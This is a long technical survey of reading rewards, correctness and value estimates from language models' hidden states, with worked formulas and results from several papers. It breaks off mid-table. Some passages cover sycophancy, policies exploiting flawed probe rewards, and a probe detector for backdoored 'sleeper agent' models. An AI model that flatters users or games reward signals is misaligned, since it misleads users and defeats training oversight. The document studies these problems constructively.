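# Reading Rewards and Value Estimates from a Language Model's Own Hidden States

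## Reward models, value estimates, hidden states and probes

Hidden-state scoring means judging a language model's answer from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading or writing the answer. These states carry information about whether the answer is likely to be correct, honest or liked by people. Since about 2021, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to turn that information into a score. They have used the scores to choose among sampled answers, to guide searches through chains of reasoning and to predict during training how an answer will turn out. In 2026, researchers also used the scores as the reward in training.

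The established tool for the same job is the reward model, usually a whole language model that developers fine-tune to grade answers. To produce the final score, a standard reward model does the same arithmetic on a hidden state as a standard probe, though the two look very different overall.

### Hidden states

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current models are transformers, networks with a stack of similar layers, and at every layer a transformer holds one vector of numbers for each token position. That vector is the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the computation as a running sum. It starts from a learned vector for the token itself, and each layer then adds two terms:

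hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network, transforms each position separately. In a model that writes from left to right, attention brings in information only from earlier positions. The hidden state at the last token of an answer can therefore include information from the prompt and the entire answer, but one in the middle only from the text up to that point.

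Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model that *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analyzes layer by layer, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A 500-token answer therefore produces 16,000 hidden states, or about 65 million numbers. When an ordinary language model picks its next token, it directly uses only the top-layer hidden state at the latest position, which it multiplies by a large matrix to get one score per word in the vocabulary. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews earlier probing work that found hidden states contain more information than these next-token predictions reveal, and hidden-state scoring depends on that extra information.

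### The reward head

A reward model keeps the transformer and replaces the final matrix with one vector of weights, w, and one constant, b. Together they form the reward head, which computes

r = w·h + b

Here h is the top-layer hidden state at the last token, and w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. In a toy model whose hidden states have three numbers instead of 4,096, suppose h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), w = (1, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.6. The products are 0.5, −0.5 and 1.6, which add up to 1.6, and adding b gives a score of 1.0. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. This number is a probability, and how the developers trained the head determines which event it refers to.

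Most reward models learn from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the standard recipe borrows the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

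where x is the prompt. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotators' actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the toy model gives a second answer the hidden state (−0.4, 0, 0). Its score is −1.0, which is 2.0 below the first answer's, so the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer is 0.88. If people preferred the first answer, the loss is 0.13. If they preferred the second, the loss is 2.13, and the update pushes the two scores towards each other.

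The constant b cancels out of the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the loss. A Bradley–Terry score is therefore meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt. In the toy case, 0.73 is the probability that the answer is preferred to one scoring zero, not the probability that it is correct.

The gradient of this loss changes the head and every weight in the transformer beneath it. For example, *CRISP* (2026), a study of cultural propriety, adds a new linear head on the last token of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B and fully fine-tunes both the head and the transformer on preference pairs. Such training changes the hidden states to suit the grading task.

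### A probe is the same formula on a frozen network

A probe is a small model that predicts some property from a network's hidden states while the network stays fixed. Barez and colleagues give the linear probe as w·h + b, followed by a logistic or similar function if the property is a category. A reward head has the same linear form. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) trained only the last layer of a reward model on top of a frozen Llama-3.2-1B and noted that this is often called linear probing. That model's hidden states have 2,048 entries, so the training fits about two thousand parameters and leaves more than a billion unchanged.

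The two share a formula but differ in which model's hidden states the readout uses, whether the network beneath it can change, how large the readout is, and what labels it learns from.

Freezing the network has consequences that one can write down. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that with fixed hidden states the Bradley–Terry loss reduces to logistic regression, one of the oldest and best understood methods in statistics. They also work out what one training step on a pair does to the score of some unrelated answer. If that answer has hidden state h′, its score changes by a positive factor times

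h′ · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ belong to the preferred and the rejected answer. The score rises if h′ lies closer in direction to the preferred answer than to the rejected one, and the words of the answer matter only through h′. A frozen readout therefore generalises exactly as well as the existing geometry allows. Where good and bad answers already sit in different directions, a few examples can be enough. Where they don't, a linear probe has nothing to find, and only fine-tuning could rearrange the space.

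Unlike the standard reward head, a probe can read any layer. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which scores answers about images, found that a linear probe some layers below the top beat a probe on the last layer at every model size tested. On one benchmark, full fine-tuning matched the earlier-layer probe only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. On another, it still trailed at 32 billion, though that fine-tuning run had stopped at step 150 of 400.

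Nadaf projected each layer's hidden state onto the trained reward head and measured the gap between the better and the worse answer. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size only about nine-tenths of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, a second reward model, it did so 64 to 78 percent of the way through, depending on the kind of comparison. These results don't show that earlier layers lack the information, because the test uses one fixed direction, which training had fitted to the top layer. An earlier layer may hold the same information along a different direction, and a probe trained on that layer can look for it.

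Readouts also vary in size. The smallest is a single weight vector. An MLP probe adds a nonlinear layer, and an attention-based probe learns which token positions to weigh most. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping the readout small. A small readout on existing features has fewer ways to go wrong than a large reward model, which can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which fail on new answers or can be exploited.

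These methods still need some labels, and much of what the head learns depends on them. In one experiment in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, the model itself had written the rejected caption in each training pair, and the head learned to distinguish human writing from machine writing. On a benchmark where machines had written both answers, the head's direction was negatively correlated with the correct labels.

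### Outcomes, steps and values

A reward is the number that reinforcement learning tries to increase. The reward is verifiable when a program can set it by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running code against tests. When no such check exists, a reward model estimates the reward, usually with a head applied to a hidden state. An implicit reward instead comes from the probabilities a model assigns to the answer's tokens.

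An outcome reward model scores a finished answer, most often for correctness. It is trained on single answers labeled right or wrong, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. In the recipe Lambert follows, developers copy the answer's label onto each of its tokens and train the head to predict that label. At each token, the head then estimates the chance that the answer will end up right.

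A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a chain of reasoning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the name covers two different targets. Some step labels record whether the step is correct, while others estimate how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer. The two can differ because a valid step may not help reach the answer.

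That second target is close to what reinforcement learning calls value, the expected final reward if the policy (the language model that writes the answers) continues from a given prompt or partial answer. If ten continuations of a half-finished proof produce seven correct results, the value at that point is about 0.7. Outcome reward models and value functions can share the same architecture, a head that outputs one number per token. Lambert distinguishes them by their targets. An outcome model learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, while a value function learns from answers sampled from the current policy, so its correct output changes as the policy does. If further training raises the success rate to nine in ten, the value of the same half-finished proof becomes about 0.9, and an estimator fitted to the earlier policy that still outputs 0.7 is out of date.

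### How a score improves answers

The simplest use of a score is best-of-N, which samples N answers, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change, but this takes the computation of N answers instead of one. Search applies the same idea to unfinished answers. The policy generates several possible next steps, the scorer scores them, and the search extends the promising ones and drops the rest.

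Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In a policy-gradient method the policy samples an answer y to a prompt x, the answer receives a reward R, and the weights move in proportion to

(R − B) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more probable. The first decides how far to go and which way. B is the baseline, an estimate of the reward to be expected on that prompt. (It has nothing to do with the constant b in the reward head.)

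Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly nine times in ten, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no baseline, nearly every sample pushes the policy at full strength, mostly towards things it already does. With B = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. Subtracting the baseline cuts the average square of the multiplier from 0.9 to 0.09, which in practice removes much of the noise in the update.

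Lambert shows that the baseline B does not change the average update, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples and still does when multiplied by B. The proof requires that B not depend on which answer was sampled, so B can be computed from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, but computing it from the hidden state at the end of the answer can bias training.

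Existing algorithms get their baselines in two main ways. Group methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) sample several answers to each prompt and use their average reward. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a separate value model, which Lambert describes as another large language model that needs updating alongside the policy. Both approaches take a lot of compute, so it is attractive to estimate the baseline from hidden states the policy has already computed, which takes little more.

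### AUC and calibration

Tests of hidden-state scores often use two measures, AUC and calibration. AUC (also AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual accuracy, so about 70 percent of answers with a predicted probability of 0.7 should be correct. Halving well-calibrated predictions would make them too low but leave the AUC unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same. Prasad and colleagues select their probes mainly by AUC and then check calibration separately.

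AUC can also mislead when it pools many prompts. A probe might give 0.9 to every answer on easy prompts and 0.2 to every answer on hard ones. Its AUC may be excellent, since most correct answers come from the easy prompts. The probe would be useless for best-of-N because all the candidates for a given prompt get the same score, but it could be close to ideal as a baseline.

### What a successful probe shows

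If a probe predicts correctness well on answers it has never seen, the hidden states contain information that can be used to predict correctness with a simple formula. Barez and colleagues caution that the probe may have detected something that only correlates with correctness, and that even if the hidden states do contain information about correctness itself, later layers may never use it.

Control tasks help show whether a probe's accuracy comes from the representation or from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a version in which each word type had a random label. A probe can succeed on the random version only by memorising words. The gap between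 the two accuracies, which they called selectivity, indicates how much the part-of-speech result depends on the representation.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are indistinguishable on accuracy alone. The MLP could have learned almost any labeling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. This is the main argument for linear probes, and it applies to any report that a larger probe works slightly better.

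A probe's controls should test for the shortcuts it might use, and in a chain of reasoning the obvious one is position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from such a chain would succeed when patched into another run. Success was more common early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting how far along the state was. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC difference of about 0.28 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.26 on a Qwen model with 7 billion. Any method that scores reasoning steps could use the same shortcut, and an AUC reported without such a control does not rule that out.

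Whether the model *uses* the information is a matter for intervention. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, deletes the probe's direction from the hidden state:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the toy example this turns (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) into roughly (−0.35, −1.42, 1.32). The product with w is now zero, so the probe outputs −0.6 for this answer and for every other. The experimenter then runs the remaining layers on the altered state. If the model's behaviour gets worse, and the deletion removed nothing else, the deleted information mattered. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. In activation patching, the experimenter instead copies the relevant part of a hidden state from one input into the run on another, and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

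Probes can recover information that a model doesn't use, and can miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image transformer that counts objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens covering the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the prediction even though probes recovered little. Nadaf found a similar mismatch in reward models, where the head's direction is known exactly. Across about 695 preference pairs per model, Nadaf compared how much each component contributed along that direction with how much the score moved after swapping the component out. The rank correlation was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM.

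Decodability is enough for some jobs, such as flagging or ranking answers. Barez and colleagues give the example of a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The detector took the difference between the average hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts, then scored each new input by the dot product of its hidden state with that difference. It reached an AUC above 0.99 without any account of the mechanism. But their survey also lists evaluating a model's safety or alignment from probe results as an inappropriate use of probing.

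### Three questions for comparing methods

The hidden states may come from the current policy, a frozen earlier copy of it, or a separate reward model. Using the current policy's states takes almost no extra computation, but they shift as training proceeds. Partly for this reason, Prasad and colleagues run their reward probes on the original model during training. The source of the states also affects results. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, smoothed the rewards of sampled answers by averaging over neighbours with similar hidden states. States from the reward model helped most, and states from the policy helped moderately. When they shuffled the reward model's states among the answers, results were worse than with ordinary training.

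A score may estimate human preference, final correctness, the soundness of a step, honesty or value, and a high AUC on one of these targets is no evidence about another. What a score estimates also depends on where its labels come from, as shown by the caption head that learned to spot human authors.

The kind of accuracy a score needs depends on its use. A score used for ranking must put answers to the same prompt in the right order. One used for search must be informative on unfinished text. One used as a baseline must give a good estimate for each prompt but doesn't have to identify the best answer, and its errors make training less efficient without changing what the policy learns on average. Use as a reward is the most demanding, because the policy will move towards whatever scores well, including answers whose high scores are wrong.

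## First rewards and values read from hidden states, 2021 to 2024

The earliest reward and value estimates read from hidden states came from value heads, small output layers that researchers attached to a language model and trained together with it. Because the whole network changed during training, these heads were closer to reward models than to probes. But the single number a head produced at a token position could usefully estimate how an answer would turn out. By the end of 2022, other researchers were looking for similar estimates in networks they left unchanged.

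### Verifiers for grade-school mathematics

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of ordinary arithmetic. The largest models of the time did badly on them, partly because an early mistake usually ruined the rest of the solution. Cobbe and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the verifier, to pick good solutions out of a batch.

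"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the training problems for only two passes, because more training made its solutions too similar. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and each solution was labeled correct if its final answer was right. The verifier started from the generator's weights and learned to predict those labels. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier chose one, which is best-of-N with an outcome reward model.

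The verifier kept the ordinary output matrix, in which each vocabulary item has its own vector of weights. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token, with weights u, and added two parameters, a gain and a bias:

score = gain × (u·h) + bias

If w is the gain times u, this is the formula for the standard reward head. The other tokens' scores could still be used to predict text. The verifier's training continued to include text prediction alongside its main task, which improved its judgments.

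By default, the verifier made a prediction after every token of the solution, and Cobbe and colleagues described it as a token-level value function. It learned more slowly than a verifier that gave one score at the end, but eventually performed better, while the end-only verifier soon overfitted. The researchers suggested that predicting throughout makes the verifier judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers. However, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the end-only verifier's performance to a similar level. Much of the token-level verifier's advantage may therefore have come from protection against overfitting.

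With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. With small training sets, verification didn't help. Accuracy rose as the verifier chose from more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the drop to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and thought this suggested that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse heuristics.

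### Predicting success before the answer exists

A verifier needs a solution to score. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), where IK stands for "I know".

The model answered each question 30 times to produce the labels. If 20 answers were correct, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". The best prediction for the probability of "know" on that question is then 20/30, or about 0.67. A value head made the prediction from the last token of the question, and training changed the whole model along with the head.

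If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, P(IK) is the value of the prompt, which makes it a natural baseline for reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues wanted to use it to make models more honest about what they know. P(IK) can be a correct value estimate without being evidence of knowledge, as in an example they credit to Owain Evans, where a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that names numbers in that range at random will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75 even if it doesn't know which numbers are composite.

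Their other measure, P(True), needs no new head or extra training. The model first answers the question. A second prompt then contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model gives to the first option in its ordinary next-word prediction. It concerns one particular answer, unlike P(IK), which comes from a trained head and concerns the question.

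Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to state P(IK) in words, as a percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, hoping this would adapt better to new tasks when given a few examples. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they kept the value head, which can also give a score at any token position.

P(True) worked poorly without examples in the prompt, and its values were typically close to 0.5. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers in mathematics and code. With these aids, answers that the largest model (52 billion parameters) rated above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers in general.

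The main test of P(IK) was whether a head trained on trivia questions would work on other tasks. The AUC figures below show how well the 52-billion-parameter model separated questions it usually got right from the rest. The four training tasks in the last column are all the listed tasks except GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUC, trained on trivia only | AUC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
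| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained model's ranking carried over well to arithmetic but only weakly to the other tasks. Its calibration carried over worse. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to almost everything. Even on arithmetic, where its AUC was 0.928, its average squared error was 0.194, not much better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Training on all four tasks cut the arithmetic error to 0.042.

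A head like this might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, but the differences were small, so general difficulty probably accounts for a good part of the signal. The score depended on more than the question's topic, since it rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint, even though the head's training data contained only bare questions.

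### Contrast-Consistent Search

Verifiers and P(IK) both need many answers that somebody can mark right or wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for cases where people can't do the marking. It uses the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation must be true. CCS searches a frozen network's hidden states for a direction that fits this rule, since such a direction might represent truth.

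1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the unchanged language model and record a hidden state for each, by default the one at the last token of the last layer.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Without this step, the easiest difference to find would be the final word itself.
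4. Apply a linear probe with a logistic function to each state. This gives p⁺, the supposed probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the same for the "No" text.
5. Adjust the probe's weights to make the sum of two losses as small as possible across all the questions.

The losses for one question are

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, so the confidence loss adds a penalty that is small only when one of the two probabilities is near zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both has a total loss of 0.25. A probe that outputs zero for both has a confidence loss of zero but a consistency loss of 1.

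To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which in the example gives 0.85 for "Yes". But a probe that rates every falsehood as certainly true and every truth as certainly false also has a loss of zero, so the losses cannot determine which end of the direction means true. For their main results, Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and used the labels only to pick the better one to report. They also describe a way to choose without labels.

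"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of CCS, a probe trained without labels, on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model, T0, because it had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. Taking the answer the model rated more probable, after correcting for any general bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe of the same kind trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. CCS was therefore 4 points more accurate than the model's own answers but 12.5 points less accurate than the labelled probe. On GPT-J, the only one of the six built like today's left-to-right chat models, CCS was right only 61.7 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50.

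Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the models to continue the pattern. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS, reading the same model's hidden states, went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. In this one model, the hidden states still contained the right answer in cases where the output had changed to a wrong one.

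### Other features that satisfy the losses

The weak point is the assumption that few features other than truth have this logical structure. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of a question has it. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a film review mentions a dog, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both losses are zero, just as they would be for a probe that detected truth perfectly.

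The proof shows only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. A linear probe on real hidden states might be unable to express most of them, and training might never find the rest. What CCS finds in practice depends on which features stand out in the hidden states, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test this, most of them on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model.

In the first experiment, researchers randomly added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. The CCS probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to 50 percent. Many of the probes instead predicted with perfect accuracy which word the prompt contained. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

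Inserting bananas was unrealistic, so the next experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt said whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive. The probes' predictions now matched Alice's opinion and depended little on the review itself. A subtler version had no fixed phrase for the probe to detect. Its prompt included earlier examples in which Alice answered questions about companies incorrectly because she disliked capitalism, and answered all other questions correctly. Almost half the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics.

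Farquhar and colleagues caution that, in the version with a stated opinion, the Alice probe may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched. Whether it detected that or Alice's opinion, it had not found the truth about the review.

They also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most and does not use consistency. The two methods agreed far more often than their accuracies alone would explain. An earlier analysis by Scott Emmons, which they cite, had found that PCA reached 97 to 98 percent of CCS's performance. So CCS's performance probably came mostly from the contrast pairs and rather little from the logical losses. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the failure similarly. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within each pair, the final word, but the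 next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

This is a strong objection to finding truth without labels, but not to the claim that hidden states contain information about truth, since the probes that Farquhar and colleagues trained with labels worked well in all their experiments. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that labels record what people believe, and that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows. The correctness probes of 2024 and 2025 mostly avoid this problem by predicting whether an answer is right, which people can check.

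### A truth probe as the reward

The output of a probe that distinguishes true answers from false ones could serve as a reward. Macijauskas (2023) tried this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, three years before larger experiments used probe scores as the sole task reward. The dissertation uses "honesty", in quotation marks, to mean only answering yes-or-no questions from standard datasets correctly.

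The probe did not read the policy's own hidden states. A template placed the policy's output in a new prompt that asked whether the text was truthful, and the program made two copies, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". Both went through UnifiedQA-v2, a separate question-answering model with 3 billion parameters. The reward was

σ(w·(h⁺ − h⁻))

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states for the two copies.

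The first attempts used a probe trained by VINC, a faster relative of CCS, and an older model, GPT-2 XL, as the policy. The average reward never passed 0.5, the level of guessing, and GPT-2 XL often produced stray symbols and line breaks instead of an answer. Macijauskas then replaced the probe with a supervised one, trained with labels, and GPT-2 XL with Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The new task was QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. On statements made from QNLI, the VINC probe had an AUC of 0.536 and the supervised probe 0.940.

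Even the better probe scored only the answers "Yes" and "No" sensibly. The policy sometimes wrote something else, and the probe's rewards for those outputs were more or less arbitrary. Some were high, so training made the policy produce those outputs more often. Macijauskas fixed this with a rule outside the probe that gave any answer other than "Yes" or "No" a reward of −1.

With that rule in place, PPO raised accuracy on QNLI from 58.3 to 81.2 percent for one version of Vicuna and from 69.0 to 87.0 percent for another. Training took at most two hours on eight GPUs. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also rose by about 1.5 points. But no run completed a full pass through the training data. The trained weights eventually became invalid numbers and the policy produced nonsense, so the reported results come from checkpoints saved before the collapse.

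QNLI's labels could have supplied the reward directly, and the probe itself needed 10,000 labelled examples. UnifiedQA-v2's training data also included the dataset from which QNLI derives. In effect, the policy learned the task through the probe from a model already trained on the material. The experiment showed that reinforcement learning on a probe's output can work, at least for a while. It did not show whether such a reward could teach a model anything for which labels are missing, which was the original appeal of CCS.

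### Subtracting a sycophancy score

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, gave the probe a smaller job. They kept an ordinary reward model and used a probe to correct one of its faults. Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and reward models can encourage it because annotators often prefer answers that agree with them. The probe read the reward model's own hidden states while it scored an answer, and the corrected reward was

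R̂ = R − λS

where R is the original reward, S is the probe's sycophancy score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. S is positive for answers that look sycophantic and negative for those that don't.

R and S have unrelated scales, so λ has to be chosen from data. Papadatos and Freedman generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems and measured how much R and S varied among the comments on the same poem. They then set λ so that the typical spread of λS was three-quarters that of R, which left the original reward with more influence on which comment won. If R had a spread of 2 points and S a spread of 3, λ would be 0.5.

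The probe needed only 398 labelled examples, a fifth of which were held back for testing. Some were survey questions on which an assistant agreed or disagreed with the user's opinion. Training on these alone would have taught the probe to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. So in another group, users were sometimes right and sometimes wrong about a film review, and only agreement with a wrong user counted as sycophantic. The rest were open-ended answers, including comments on poems. At layer 16, which the researchers judged the best compromise, the probe classified 94 percent of the held-back examples correctly.

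They optimised the corrected reward by best-of-N sampling instead of reinforcement learning, with OpenChat-3.5 writing up to 32 comments per prompt. The user asked for feedback on each poem three times: once without giving an opinion, once after saying they liked the poem, and once after saying they disliked it. GPT-4 then judged whether the feedback after each stated opinion was more positive than the feedback given without one. They measured sycophancy by the positivity gap, which is how often the feedback became more positive when the user liked the poem minus how often it did when the user disliked it. For Starling-LM, another chat model they measured, these rates were 70 percent and 7 percent, a gap of 63 percentage points.

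With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the sycophancy gap on 300 poems grew as N increased, but it shrank when the probe's penalty was applied. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, selecting by the original reward already reduced sycophancy, contrary to what Papadatos and Freedman had expected, and the penalty made sycophancy fall faster as N increased.

Tone could explain part of the result. In the poem examples used to train the probe, the non-sycophantic comment was always neutral, while the sycophantic one was clearly positive or negative. A probe that only distinguished neutral comments from positive or negative ones would also narrow the gap. The probe can't have been doing only that, because it also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on multiple-choice political questions that were not in its training data. Papadatos and Freedman left measuring any loss of answer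 quality to later work. Best-of-N is also a milder test than reinforcement learning, which could move the policy towards equally flattering comments that the probe misses.

### RE-Control and Pref-CTRL

RE-Control, the method introduced in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses a value estimate to change the model's hidden states while it generates text. It does not use the estimate to rank answers or train the policy.

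It starts with a set of answers, a score for each finished answer from an ordinary reward model, and the language model's hidden state at every token. A small value network learns to predict the score from the hidden state. At the last token its target is the reward itself. At every earlier token, the target is the network's own current estimate for the next token:

V(hₜ) should equal V(hₜ₊₁), and at the end V(h_T) should equal r

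This is a form of the Bellman equation, the standard rule in reinforcement learning for spreading a final reward back over the steps that led to it. When several answers share a beginning, the estimate for the shared part settles near their average reward. The language model stays frozen throughout. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026), which builds on the method, reports that the value network has only three layers.

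During generation, RE-Control computes the hidden state hₜ as usual and then looks for a small vector u to add to it. It moves u repeatedly in the direction that raises the estimated value:

u ← u + α∇V(hₜ + u)

Here α is the step size and ∇V is the gradient, the direction in which V increases fastest. The model then generates its next token from hₜ + u instead of hₜ, and the process repeats at the next position.

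Suppose the toy head from the previous section, with weights (1, 0.5, 0.8), estimates value. The hidden state (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) scored 1.0. The gradient of a linear formula is its weight vector, so one step with α = 0.5 adds (0.5, 0.25, 0.4) and raises the score to about 1.95. With a linear value estimate, every edit would point in the same direction at every token, which would amount to adding a fixed steering vector. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) groups RE-Control with related methods, several of which add such a vector. A network with nonlinear layers can produce different edits for different hidden states.

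The estimated value nearly doubled in the toy case, but the arithmetic produces that increase whether or not the answer improves. The edit helps only if the value network is still accurate for hidden states that no real text produced. That becomes less likely the further u moves, and Ashrafi and colleagues found a limit when they varied the settings of their own version. The average reward peaked at 100 steps with α = 0.5, and more steps or a larger α lowered it.

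Kong and colleagues reported that RE-Control outperformed existing methods for aligning a model at the time of use and needed far fewer resources than fine-tuning. It still requires training a value network, however, and *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) notes that this network was trained on data from 349,000 prompts in SHP, a collection of human preferences between Reddit comments. Storing the hidden states would take nearly 290 gigabytes if each answer had 100 tokens and each state had 4,096 two-byte numbers. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) proposes optimising the reward directly instead, which requires neither a separate value network nor token-by-token edits.

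RE-Control trains its value network on the score of each answer separately, even though datasets such as SHP consist of pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Pref-CTRL, by Ashrafi and colleagues, keeps the network but adds a margin loss, the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the values at the end of the two answers. A third term in the loss penalises the squared difference between the value of the model's own finished answer and that of the preferred one, to stop the estimates from diverging.

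Three language models, from the Llama, DeepSeek and GPT families, judged whether the resulting answers were better than the ones people had preferred. The table gives the percentage each judged better, in that order. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), included for comparison, is a common way of fine-tuning a model on preference pairs.

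| Dataset and model | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
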